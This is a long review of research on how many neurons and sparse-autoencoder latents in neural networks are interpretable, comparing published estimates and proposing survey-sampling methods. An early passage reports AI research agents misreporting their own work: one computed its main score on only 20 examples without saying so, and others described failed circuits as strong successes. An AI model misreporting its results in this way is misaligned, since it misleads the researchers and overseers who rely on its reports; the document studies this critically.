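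Three of the paper's authors checked the projects against a list of possible failures, with one reviewer per project, and found 87. An automated system built on Claude Code used the same checklist and found 67 of these, plus 51 that the reviewers had not recorded. Finding many of the 51 required running the code. In one project, for example, an agent had calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this in its report. Others came from reading the checklist differently, especially on when repeated code counts as redundant. The system also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which tends to raise the total.

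The most common failure in the reports' reasoning was a lack of error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results. This affected all 20 projects by AI agents and 4 of the 10 by people, or 80% overall. The human projects were not a random sample, so their 40% rate is only a rough guide to the field. If the field's rate is close to that, a funnel plot of interpretability papers would have to leave out a large share of them.

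Some of the AI agents also reported failures as successes. One said its results "strongly supported" the expected Mary-and-John circuit, although the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the full model's, meaning it slightly favored the wrong name. Another claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Anyone relying on the reports alone would have counted both as positive results.

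Bai and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been repeating conclusions from their training data. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues more broadly that if researchers rarely publish failed experiments, AI systems trained on the literature will have few examples of evidence against a hypothesis. Publication bias could then make AI agents more likely to report success. The two circuits fit this explanation but don't establish it, since an agent may also have learned that people prefer good news.

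### Two papers that disagreed

Publishing every result would not be enough if nobody could tell how the results fit together. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. Two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory accounts of how small trained networks perform group operations, a family of calculations that includes modular addition. In 2025, a third paper found that both accounts were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

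Someone tallying positive results would have counted the first two papers as two successes. Readers could discover the conflict only because both teams had published, and a third team had to resolve it. Most circuits have been studied by only one team.

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for continuous review to supplement ordinary peer review. Researchers would use a shared website to post replications, failed attempts, partial results and objections to specific claims, and would revise them as new evidence arrived. The site would also track which claims depend on which others, so that readers could see what else was in doubt if one failed.

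Researchers report some failed interpretations informally. Lan and colleagues describe a comment on the forum LessWrong in which a researcher retested the Mary-and-John circuit with a different method. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original measure had suggested. This failure is public, but someone who reads only the original paper won't learn about it. Researchers should therefore check comments, appendices and code repositories, as well as papers, before concluding that failed interpretations go unreported.

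The proposed website doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need many active users. It would have its own selection problem if people posted only the failures they found surprising. A shared archive of failures is useful for finding problems, but researchers can't use it to estimate a failure rate unless people also record their uneventful successes.

### The failures that did appear

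Interpretability researchers do publish negative results, sometimes prominently. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple probes trained directly on the model's activations outperformed probes that used the autoencoders' latents, particularly on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The critical results from Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues also reached a wide audience.

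These papers are good evidence that the field doesn't suppress criticism of its main methods. They are much weaker evidence that it publishes failed interpretations of individual units. A failure of a well-known method interests everyone who uses it, but few people would read about an obscure latent that a researcher spent a week trying to understand before giving up. The field could therefore be open about the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders and still publish few of the latents that nobody could explain.

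The usual incentives discourage reports of small failures. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* presents a survey by the publisher Springer Nature. Among researchers who had null results they thought worth sharing but had not tried to publish in a journal, 69% were concerned that journals would be unlikely to accept the results, and 35% that other researchers would be less likely to cite them. Lan and colleagues likewise argue that checking other people's interpretability work brings little prestige.

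Researchers also have incentives to publish failed interpretations. They can post results online without a journal's permission, and a convincing refutation of a well-known paper can build a researcher's reputation. In *zroe1's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion about reproducing AI safety papers, one commenter predicts that the community would be "very welcoming" to a post disputing a paper's findings. Rigour need not reduce a paper's influence either. Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered studies received slightly more citations than the others they compared, though the researchers who preregister may differ in other ways.

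If researchers are rewarded for refutations, the published refutations may be exaggerated too. Suppose a method really achieves 80% of what its inventors reported, and 20 teams retest it, with results that vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If only the lowest result attracts enough interest to be published, the published figure will average about 24% of the original claim. The other 19 teams, most of which found that the method works fairly well, would have little reason to write a paper.

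## How common are clean correspondences among units picked at random?

Researchers can avoid much of this selection by drawing units at random, or by scoring every unit in a layer, and reporting the failures along with the successes. Several teams have done this since 2017. Their estimates of the share of interpretable units range from less than 1% to 100%, partly because they asked different questions. To interpret any of these figures, we need to know which units the team sampled, who judged them, what counted as a success and what the team compared them with.

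### Counts in image models

David Bau and colleagues made one of the first large counts in 2017, with a method they called Network Dissection. They assembled 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they highlighted the parts of every image where its activation was in its own top 0.5%. They then compared the highlighted area with the area showing each concept, adding up both over the whole collection:

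overlap = area that is highlighted and shows the concept / area that is highlighted or shows the concept

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, because if the highlighted area and the concept's area are the same size, an overlap of 0.04 means only about 8% of the highlighted area shows the concept. It is still well above chance, since a concept that covers 0.5% of the images would fill only about 0.5% of a randomly highlighted area.

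The team also asked people to describe each unit in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (76%), and for between 49% and 67% of the units in earlier layers. When the team randomly rotated a layer, which mixes its units together, Network Dissection found far fewer detectors. By contrast, Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions in BERT as easily as for individual neurons.

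Roland Zimmermann and colleagues ran a much larger test with people in 2023. They showed each participant images that activated a randomly chosen unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, and found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. People also did much worse when the new images activated the unit less extremely. A year later, the researchers replaced the participants with an automated score, applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models, and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

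GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, whose deep layers Cammarata describes as messy. He reports that ordinary architectural improvements, with no change to the network's size or training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easily interpretable. This is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann's result, though both could be right. Cammarata judged the last layer, while Zimmermann's units came from many layers, including early ones that have always been easy to interpret. Their tests also differ, and a unit that responds to both cats and cars could do well on Zimmermann's because participants would see both among the reference images and could look for either.

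### Language models up to 2024

Mor Geva and colleagues (2021) drew ten neurons at random from each of the 16 layers of a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, experts read the 25 text fragments that activated it most strongly and wrote down any pattern that appeared in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons.

By that measure, 100% of neurons were interpretable in 2021. But the experts found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so the typical neuron did not correspond to a single pattern. Requiring a pattern to appear in only three of 25 fragments is also lenient, given that Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in about a third of their sets of random sentences.

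In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had raters look for a single hypothesis that explained a neuron's strongest activations, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The raters could quickly find one for about 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models and about 60% in models with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The gain was smaller in the largest models. Anthropic had designed the new function to make neurons more interpretable, and this result is good evidence that architecture affects interpretability.

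The 1.7% figure comes from Bills and colleagues, who described and scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For 5,203 of them, GPT-4's predictions correlated above 0.7 with the neuron's real activations, on a test that mixed strongly activating texts with random ones. With random texts alone, 732 neurons (0.2%) exceeded 0.7. Cammarata, who started the project, calls 1.7% the result of its "most generous measure". Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4 was not the only reason for the low scores.

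*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) reported the lowest rating for neurons the same year. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A rater gave each unit up to 14 points, based on how confidently, specifically and consistently the rater could explain it and whether its effect on the output made sense. The rater saw examples from across the unit's range of activations, not only from the top. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

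Comparing neurons and latents on one scale was a strength of that study and helped persuade the field to switch to sparse autoencoders. The comparison is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the model had only one small layer and the dictionary spread the same activity over eight times as many units. Later teams that drew latents at random from larger models also got high scores, but Heap and colleagues found equally high scores in networks with random weights.

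To count special neurons without first interpreting them, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in each. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had such counterparts, and these usually had a clear interpretation. The other neurons could be interpretable too, since two networks may divide up the same material in different but equally sensible ways.

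### The 90% estimate

In October 2026, Cammarata published a much higher estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary. He reports similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

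A neuron in these models has two poles because its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions. It is reasonable to study the poles separately, but the share of clean poles can differ from the share of clean neurons. If 20 of the 200 poles in 100 neurons lack a single main job, those 20 could belong to as few as 10 neurons or as many as 20. Between 80% and 90% of the neurons would then have one main job on each side, and for some of them the two jobs would be unrelated. Those neurons would count as clean in Cammarata's audit but not under a definition that requires the whole neuron to respond to one concept.

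Cammarata says the figure also depends on how far down a neuron's activation range the researcher looks. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected to Trump, and one for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related things and seldom make a neuron illegible. The count also depends on the layer, and on whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. He would rather not have a single score, but says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number.

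Cammarata's tools also make mistakes. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding words. Cammarata says that functions that seem unrelated nearly always turn out to be related when his team looks closely.

Re-examining only the units that seem to lack a clean correspondence can only raise the estimate of how common such correspondences are. Suppose a tool classifies 90 of 100 units as having one job, and it is wrong about a tenth of the units in each group. If researchers re-examine only the ten failures, they will correct one and report 91. If they re-examine all 100, they will also find nine units that should have failed, and the total will be 82. This mistake is easy to make because the failures are more interesting to investigate.

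Cammarata also reports that about 97% of neurons in small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered their strong activations. This is a looser standard than having one main job, since a neuron with five related jobs would meet it.

### Predicting when a neuron will fire

A month later, Tigges and four colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published a more technical companion paper on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which parts of the network drive a neuron and which parts use its output, rather than sorting the texts that activate the neuron by topic. They grouped activations that work the same way into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

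This approach can group texts that look unrelated, on the principled ground that the network processes them the same way. It also changes what the count means. Tigges and colleagues treat similarity of meaning as a secondary question and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They conclude that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions that a short description can capture, which is a weaker claim than that each neuron represents one concept.

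In one of their three tests of the descriptions, a language model that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. The kind of error it makes determines what share of the passages it picks out activate the neuron. Suppose it is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that do not, and that one passage in 1,000 activates it. In 100,000 ordinary passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with 4,995 that do not, so fewer than 2% of its choices would be right. If all its errors were missed activations, its test accuracy could still be 95%, but every passage it picked out would activate the neuron. Random passages are also the easiest kind to rule out, as in the earlier example of the latent for cancer.

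The second test measured how much of a neuron's work a simulation could do. The researchers switched off the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a language model had predicted from the description:

share recovered = (error with neuron off − error with simulated activations) / (error with neuron off − lowest error that restoration could achieve)

When they simulated strong activations, the result was 73% of the damage that could be repaired, not of all the damage. If the best possible restoration repaired 80% of the harm, the simulation would have repaired 0.73 × 80%, or about 58%. I would still give this test more weight than the first, because to do well a description has to predict roughly where the neuron is active and how strongly, not just get the general topic right. Mistakes also lower the score more where the model relies on the neuron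 more.

Finally, the team's AI agents used descriptions of the neurons to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the agents understood what drives the strongest activations. The test can't show what else activates the neurons, and how impressive the result is depends on how many attempts the agents had.

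### Why the strong activations get most of the attention

All three tests concentrate on strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues have a better reason for this than earlier researchers. They report that a neuron has most of its effect on later parts of the network in the 6% of cases where its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This fits their finding that the model does nearly as well without most of its weaker expert activations.

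If the weak activations have little effect, it makes sense not to count them as extra meanings. Here the researchers measured that effect, whereas the argument about the Golden Gate Bridge latent's weak activations rested mostly on judgement.

But a small average effect on predictions could hide a large effect on a few inputs. Someone who wants to detect a rare and dangerous behaviour may care about activations that hardly affect predictions on ordinary text. For such cases, testingthewaters suggests checking whether the explanation of a neuron predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. A neuron for "boat" might pass all of Goodfire's tests and still add nothing to what a reader already knows from the passage about the Titanic.

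### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by looking at outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that a neuron multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The activation determines how much of the list is added or subtracted, but the list stays the same. The neuron that adds "John" for both password software and a Gospel therefore can't add a different list for each.

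In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Because they counted cases rather than neurons, this does not show that 99% of neurons are clean. The "John" neuron passes in every case even though it is active on unrelated subjects. A rate of 1% could also mean that one neuron in 100 always mixes two concepts, or that every neuron does so once in 100 activations.

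The result does weaken one of the main objections to neurons, that their effects are too mixed up to follow. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge spread over many units can still be interpretable.

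Their second paper tests neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. For detection and steering, the researchers or an AI agent first looked for suitable neurons, using their descriptions, top-activating passages and effects on the output. These results therefore show only that some useful neurons exist. A few good neurons for "harmful" are enough to make a decent detector, whatever the network's other several hundred thousand neurons are like.

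### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates, including Bolukbasi and colleagues' earlier test of BERT.

| Study | Units | Who or what judged them | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | All 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer | People | Agreement on a description | 76% |
| Geva and colleagues, 2021 | 160 random neurons in a language model | Experts | A pattern in at least 3 of the top 25 texts | 100%, with 3.6 patterns each |
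| Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | 25 random neurons in BERT, on four text collections | Two annotators per set | Both saw a pattern in the top ten sentences | 80% of sets, compared with 14% for random sentences |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Neurons in Anthropic's language models | Raters who did not know the model | A quick hypothesis for the strongest activations | 35%, or 60% with a new activation function |
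| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 767 random units in nine image models | Over 130,000 responses from people | Telling a strongly activating image from a weakly activating one | No newer model beat GoogLeNet |
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Correlation above 0.7 between predicted and real activations | 1.7%, or 0.2% on random text |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons and latents in a one-layer model | A human rater | Median score out of 14, across the range of activations | 0 for neurons, 12 for latents |
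| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits | One main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AI agents and a judge model | Telling activating text from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Sampled cases of neurons contributing to an output | Readings of what each neuron adds | Two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or less |

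Only some of these results are percentages of units. The 95% is the accuracy of descriptions, so it does not confirm that 90–95% of neurons are clean. The 1% is also not the complement of the 90%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the best baselines, testing random sentences and random directions as well as neurons. A finding that 90% of poles have one main job needs the same comparisons. If the same audit found one main job for 80% of random directions, most of the apparent order would come from the texts or from the person judging them.

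### Why 1.7% and 90% can both be right

Cammarata compares the 1.7% with his own estimate to show how much has changed. The two figures come from models released more than five years apart, but they also measure different things. Bills and colleagues asked whether a short description could predict a neuron's activation at every token in the test texts, while Cammarata asks whether a pole has one main job.

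A single neuron can easily fail the first test and pass the second. The highest correlation that a description can achieve is the square root of the share of the variation it explains:

highest possible score = √(share of variation explained)

A score of 0.7 therefore requires a description that accounts for about half the variation. Suppose the Titanic accounts for 40% of the variation in the Titanic neuron's activations on the test texts, and other ships, steam engines and predictions of the word "boat" account for the rest. Even a perfect description of its response to the Titanic would score at most √0.4, or 0.63. Bills and colleagues would have counted the neuron among the 98.3% that fell short of 0.7, but Cammarata would count it as having one main function and some related ones.

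He could reasonably reply that his verdict is better, since someone who knows about the Titanic neuron understands something real about the network. But a researcher who wants to predict the neuron's activation on new text would prefer the stricter test.

### What has improved, and what has loosened

Definitions alone can change the figure greatly. In 2022, before any of the newer models or tools existed, Elhage and colleagues found 35%, about 20 times the 1.7% that Bills and colleagues found a year later. Geva and colleagues had found 100% even earlier. The models differed, but GPT-2 XL, which Bills and colleagues used, is an ordinary language model from the same period, so the choice of test probably explains most of this gap. High figures for random neurons are therefore not new, but researchers now take them as evidence that the neurons are clean.

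There has also been real progress, though it is harder to measure. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 gives the most direct evidence about models. He retrained both the original architecture and an improved one, and reports that the original's deep layers still come out messy. If the same person with the same tools finds one version messy and the other clean, looser definitions can't explain the difference. He also trained the improved network at sizes across a 300-fold range and found it broadly legible at every size. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not pack unrelated things together. So far the judgement is mostly his own, but he has put the network online for others to browse.

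For language models, the closest thing to a common scale is the correlation between predicted and real activations. With GPT-4's predictions, this correlation averaged 0.160 in Chen's sample of GPT-2 XL neurons. Choi and colleagues averaged 0.38 for Llama neurons with a general-purpose scorer, after choosing the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron. The comparison is rough because the texts and scoring models differed, but it suggests that newer models and better descriptions have about doubled the score.

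It also suggests an upper limit on the share of neurons that reach 0.7. If no score is negative and the average is 0.38, that share can't be more than 0.38/0.7, or about 54%, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.38. The true share is probably far lower. Llama and Qwen are different models, and the AI agents of late 2026 write better descriptions than the tools of 2024 did, so the limit doesn't apply to Cammarata's neurons. Still, the old test would probably give a figure well above 1.7% and well below 90% for a modern model.

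A team could check this by applying the 2023 test to Qwen3-32B and Cammarata's audit to GPT-2 XL. If the audit gave 80% for GPT-2 XL, the definition would account for most of the change, whereas 10% would mean that newer networks are much cleaner than old ones. Bills and colleagues have already released their neurons' top-activating examples, so at least half of this experiment should be easy.

Researchers interpret the same evidence differently. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still describe polysemanticity as widespread in large language models, and built a team of AI agents to describe neurons with several meanings. Tigges and colleagues also use agents and find neurons with several modes, but emphasise that one mode usually dominates. Some of the disagreement would be resolved if each team reported how much of a neuron's effect its main mode accounts for.

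### Smaller shares, larger numbers

inneratom-ai published the first detailed reply to the technical paper on 28 November 2026. It concerns sparsity rather than meaning. Across its 23 open models, larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, because the total grows much faster than the share falls. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many per token. The number rose about sixfold across the Qwen3 family, 2.3-fold across OLMo and 1.4-fold across Granite, although each family covers a different range of sizes.

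This matters for understanding a whole network. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token. If 2–4% of these were not understood, as Cammarata estimates for poles in Qwen3-32B, every token would have roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained activations. Researchers would still have to work out how the other 275,000 or so fit together.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, seems to have had something like this in mind. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure does not contradict the 90%, since someone can know most of the words in a language and still be unable to follow a legal argument in it. Neel Nanda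 objects more directly to the definition. In the words of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he thinks the claim "stretches 'readable' too far".

inneratom-ai also found a reason to be careful with models that have separate experts. An expert's neurons see only the tokens that the model's router sends to that expert. In such models, the neurons looked unusually selective, in the sense that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, most of that expert's neurons will look like number neurons.

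To test this explanation, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from the grouping, and any sensible way of grouping similar tokens would have produced it. This selection effect occurs inside the network, so sampling neurons at random does not remove it.

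The routing effect may not apply to Goodfire's results. inneratom-ai has not run the test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata's 90% comes from Qwen3-32B, which has no separate experts, and he says that both kinds of model give roughly similar results. The routing effect doesn't justify rejecting the 90%, but it is a good reason to repeat the technical paper's tests on a model without separate experts.

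### Who did the measuring

The two Goodfire papers are not independent of each other, because Cammarata wrote one and co-wrote the other. Goodfire also sells interpretability products, so it gains if customers believe that networks are easy to read. But Cammarata had been pessimistic for years, and the essay rejects some of his own best-known work.

Support from outside the company is therefore more valuable. Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to persuade the field that neurons were the wrong unit. Before either Goodfire paper appeared, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons can be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents, and introduced a method for tracing circuits with neurons. inneratom-ai credits this line of work to Transluce, a separate research organisation.

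Linsefors also doubts that neurons are in superposition. One of her reasons is that a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts yielded fewer active parts than there are neurons, so the parts would not need to share neurons. That method also comes from Goodfire, so it adds less independent support than it appears to.

All this outside work concerns sparsity, outputs or the theory of superposition. None of it repeats the count of poles with one main job, so the 90% figure still rests on Goodfire's preliminary audits. inneratom-ai promised a labelling study to test that figure but had not published it by early December 2026. A useful study would need to label the same poles under both Cammarata's rule and a stricter one, because a result of 40% under a stricter rule alone would not contradict his estimate.

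## How could a model's internals be sampled representatively?

The existing estimates are hard to compare because each team chose its own units, texts and definition of success. Survey statisticians have standard ways to make such choices in advance, as the teams that mapped the mouse brain did. Most of these methods would work on a neural network with little change, and researchers have the advantage of being able to list every unit and measure any of them.

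### From a claim to a list of units

A survey starts with a specific claim to test. "Most latents are clean" does not imply "most of the activity in this layer passes through clean latents", because a few latents that aren't clean could account for most of the activity. The claim should also name the layers, the dictionary, the kind of text and the network, since a survey of one model supports a claim only about that model.

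Next, researchers need a sampling frame, the complete list of units they will sample from. The network's design determines the list of neurons, while a training run produces the list of latents. The frame should record each unit's layer and how often and how strongly it is active on a large reference collection of text, and it should include units that are never active.

Researchers can then divide the list into groups, or strata, by layer and activation frequency, and sample each group separately. This prevents a sample from missing the late layers or the most frequently active latents by chance. With 30 layers and three frequency bands, there are 90 groups, so drawing ten latents from each would give a sample of 900.

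Finally, they fix every unit's inclusion probability, which is its chance of entering the sample. The probabilities can differ between groups, but researchers have to know them, and none can be zero if the survey is to describe the whole list. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) sampled 150 latents from a model that predicts protein structure, all from one band of fairly low activation frequency. They chose this band after an earlier sampling design had given a null result. Of the 141 latents that passed an initial screening, 17 (12%) passed their test of interpretability. They report all this openly, but the 12% can't be extended to latents outside the band, because those had no chance of selection.

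### Weighting each unit by its chance of selection

If some units are more likely than others to enter the sample, the plain share of clean units in the sample is misleading. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing by each unit's inclusion probability, πᵢ:

estimated number of clean units = sum of 1/πᵢ over the clean units in the sample

A sampled unit that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 units. The estimate is right on average because each clean unit on the list has probability πᵢ of being selected and adds 1/πᵢ if it is, which is 1 in expectation. This holds however the clean units are distributed among the groups.

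Suppose that a dictionary has 100,000 latents, and researchers sample 100 from each of three groups:

| Group | Latents | Share of total activation | Judged clean, out of 100 | Latents each one stands for | Estimated clean latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 5,000 | 60% | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Middling | 35,000 | 30% | 70 | 350 | 24,500 |
| Rare | 60,000 | 10% | 85 | 600 | 51,000 |

The estimates add up to 77,500, so 77.5% of the latents are clean, give or take about 5 percentage points (a 95% margin of error). To find how much of the activity passes through clean latents, the researchers weight the groups by activation instead:

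0.60 × 40% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.10 × 85% = 53.5%

The margin here is about 6 points. This version assumes that clean latents are about as active as the others in their group. If they aren't, researchers should also multiply each latent's weight by its total activation and divide by the sum of those weights over the whole sample.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A latent picked at random from the dictionary has a 77.5% chance of being clean, but clean latents account for little more than half of the activity. The raw share of clean latents in the sample, 195 of 300 or 65%, is not an estimate of either quantity.

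The design also affects precision. A simple random sample of 300 latents would include only about 15 frequent ones. The margin of error for the share of latents would still be about 5 points, but the margin for the share of activity would rise from 6 points to about 15. Researchers who care only about activity could sample latents with probability proportional to their total activation. The unweighted share of clean latents in that sample would then estimate the share of activity.

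Weighting also lets researchers save money by concentrating on promising units without distorting the estimated success rate. Jedryszek and Crook compared separately trained dictionaries and found that latents that reappeared in all of them were more likely to pass. Of the 17 most stable latents, 9 passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. A team that tested only the stable ones would report a success rate of 53%, when the rate for all 141 was 12%. It would also miss four of the five passing latents that responded to functional sites in proteins, such as places that bind zinc.

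Suppose instead that the team tested all 17 stable latents and a random 31 of the other 124. It would expect about two passes among the 31, and each would count as four because only a quarter of the 124 were tested. Adding the 9 passes among the stable latents would give an estimate of 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 passes, the true total, from 48 tests instead of 141. With so few passes, the estimate could easily be off by several latents, but it would not be biased towards the stable ones.

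### A second draw, for the texts

A random sample of latents can still give a distorted picture if researchers judge each latent by its strongest activations. They should also draw a separate random sample of texts, and test each description on different passages from the ones used to write it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how the benchmark SAEBench does this. For each latent, a language model writes a description from 15 passages, ten of which are among those that activate the latent most strongly. The benchmark then tests the description on 14 other passages, ten of which it draws at random.

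A survey can sample separately from passages that activate the latent at different strengths, passages that nearly fit its description, and ordinary text, then reweight the results as in importance sampling. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much labeling this saves in image models. They estimated that having three people check one description against every image in their collection would cost about $600. By choosing the most informative images and reweighting the results, they matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth as many labels.

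A rater who sees too few passages may call a neuron "clean" when it has a rare second meaning. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If a second meaning accounts for 2% of a neuron's activations, a rater who sees 40 randomly chosen activating passages has a 45% chance of missing it. Researchers should therefore report how many passages the raters saw. They should also draw the passages from the kind of text on which people will use the labels, as testingthewaters argues.

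### Writing the rules and hiding the answers

Researchers should write the scoring rules before anyone sees the sampled units. The rules should cover any choice that could change a verdict, such as how weak an activation still counts and how broad a concept may be. They should also score distinct questions separately. Jedryszek and Crook, for example, ask whether a latent's examples have something in common, whether someone can describe it, and whether the description makes correct predictions. For all 17 latents that passed their first test, the description named the right amino acids, but protein annotations supported only 11 of the 16 testable claims about where in a protein the latent was active. The other five claims may not all be wrong, because some of the tests had too little data. Still, a survey that recorded only whether the amino acids were right would not have shown that these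 claims lacked support.

Their study also shows why the rules should specify the negative examples. In their main test, an AI judge saw four stretches of protein that activated a latent and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out. The judge was right 34.3% of the time, and a simple rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. The rule also passed 16 of the 17 latents that the judge had passed. The test therefore mostly measured whether a latent responds to one amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using odd ones out whose highlighted amino acids match those in the real examples, so that the judge has to notice something else.

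Raters shouldn't know whether a set of examples comes from a neuron, a latent or a null unit (one included because it lacks the property in question). They also shouldn't see anyone else's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, used human raters to check an AI judge. The rating form showed them the judge's answer, which, according to the paper, may have biased their own answers towards it.

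The survey should include known positives as well as nulls. Jedryszek and Crook used 20 latents known to respond to particular amino acids, and at first their judge identified the odd one out only 17% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy rose to 97% when they raised the limit on the judge's answers from 16 tokens to 512. Without these controls, they could have concluded that the model had almost no interpretable latents.

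Raters need to be able to answer "no hypothesis", and those answers need to count in the total. Suppose raters judge 100 latents and find 60 clean, 20 with several unrelated meanings and 20 that they can't explain. The clean share is 60%. Dropping the unexplained latents as missing data would raise it to 75%, even though a sceptic would want to know about those latents in particular.

### Correcting for raters who see patterns in anything

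Null units and known positives provide the two numbers needed to correct for raters' mistakes. Sensitivity is the chance that a rater calls a truly clean unit clean. The false-positive rate is the chance that a rater calls an unclean one clean. The observed share then mixes correct and mistaken verdicts:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

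true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, using a set of examples with known answers.

The BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues has most of the necessary numbers. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in 14% of the random sets. The study did not measure sensitivity. If we assume that it was 95%,

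true share = (0.80 − 0.14) / (0.95 − 0.14) ≈ 81%

The correction hardly changes the result, because the false positives and the missed patterns nearly cancel out. But the 81% depends on the assumed sensitivity. At 85% sensitivity the estimate would be 93%, and below 80% it would exceed 100%, which is impossible. The samples were also small (25 sets for neurons and 29 random sets), so the margin of error is about 20 points even if the assumed sensitivity is exactly right.

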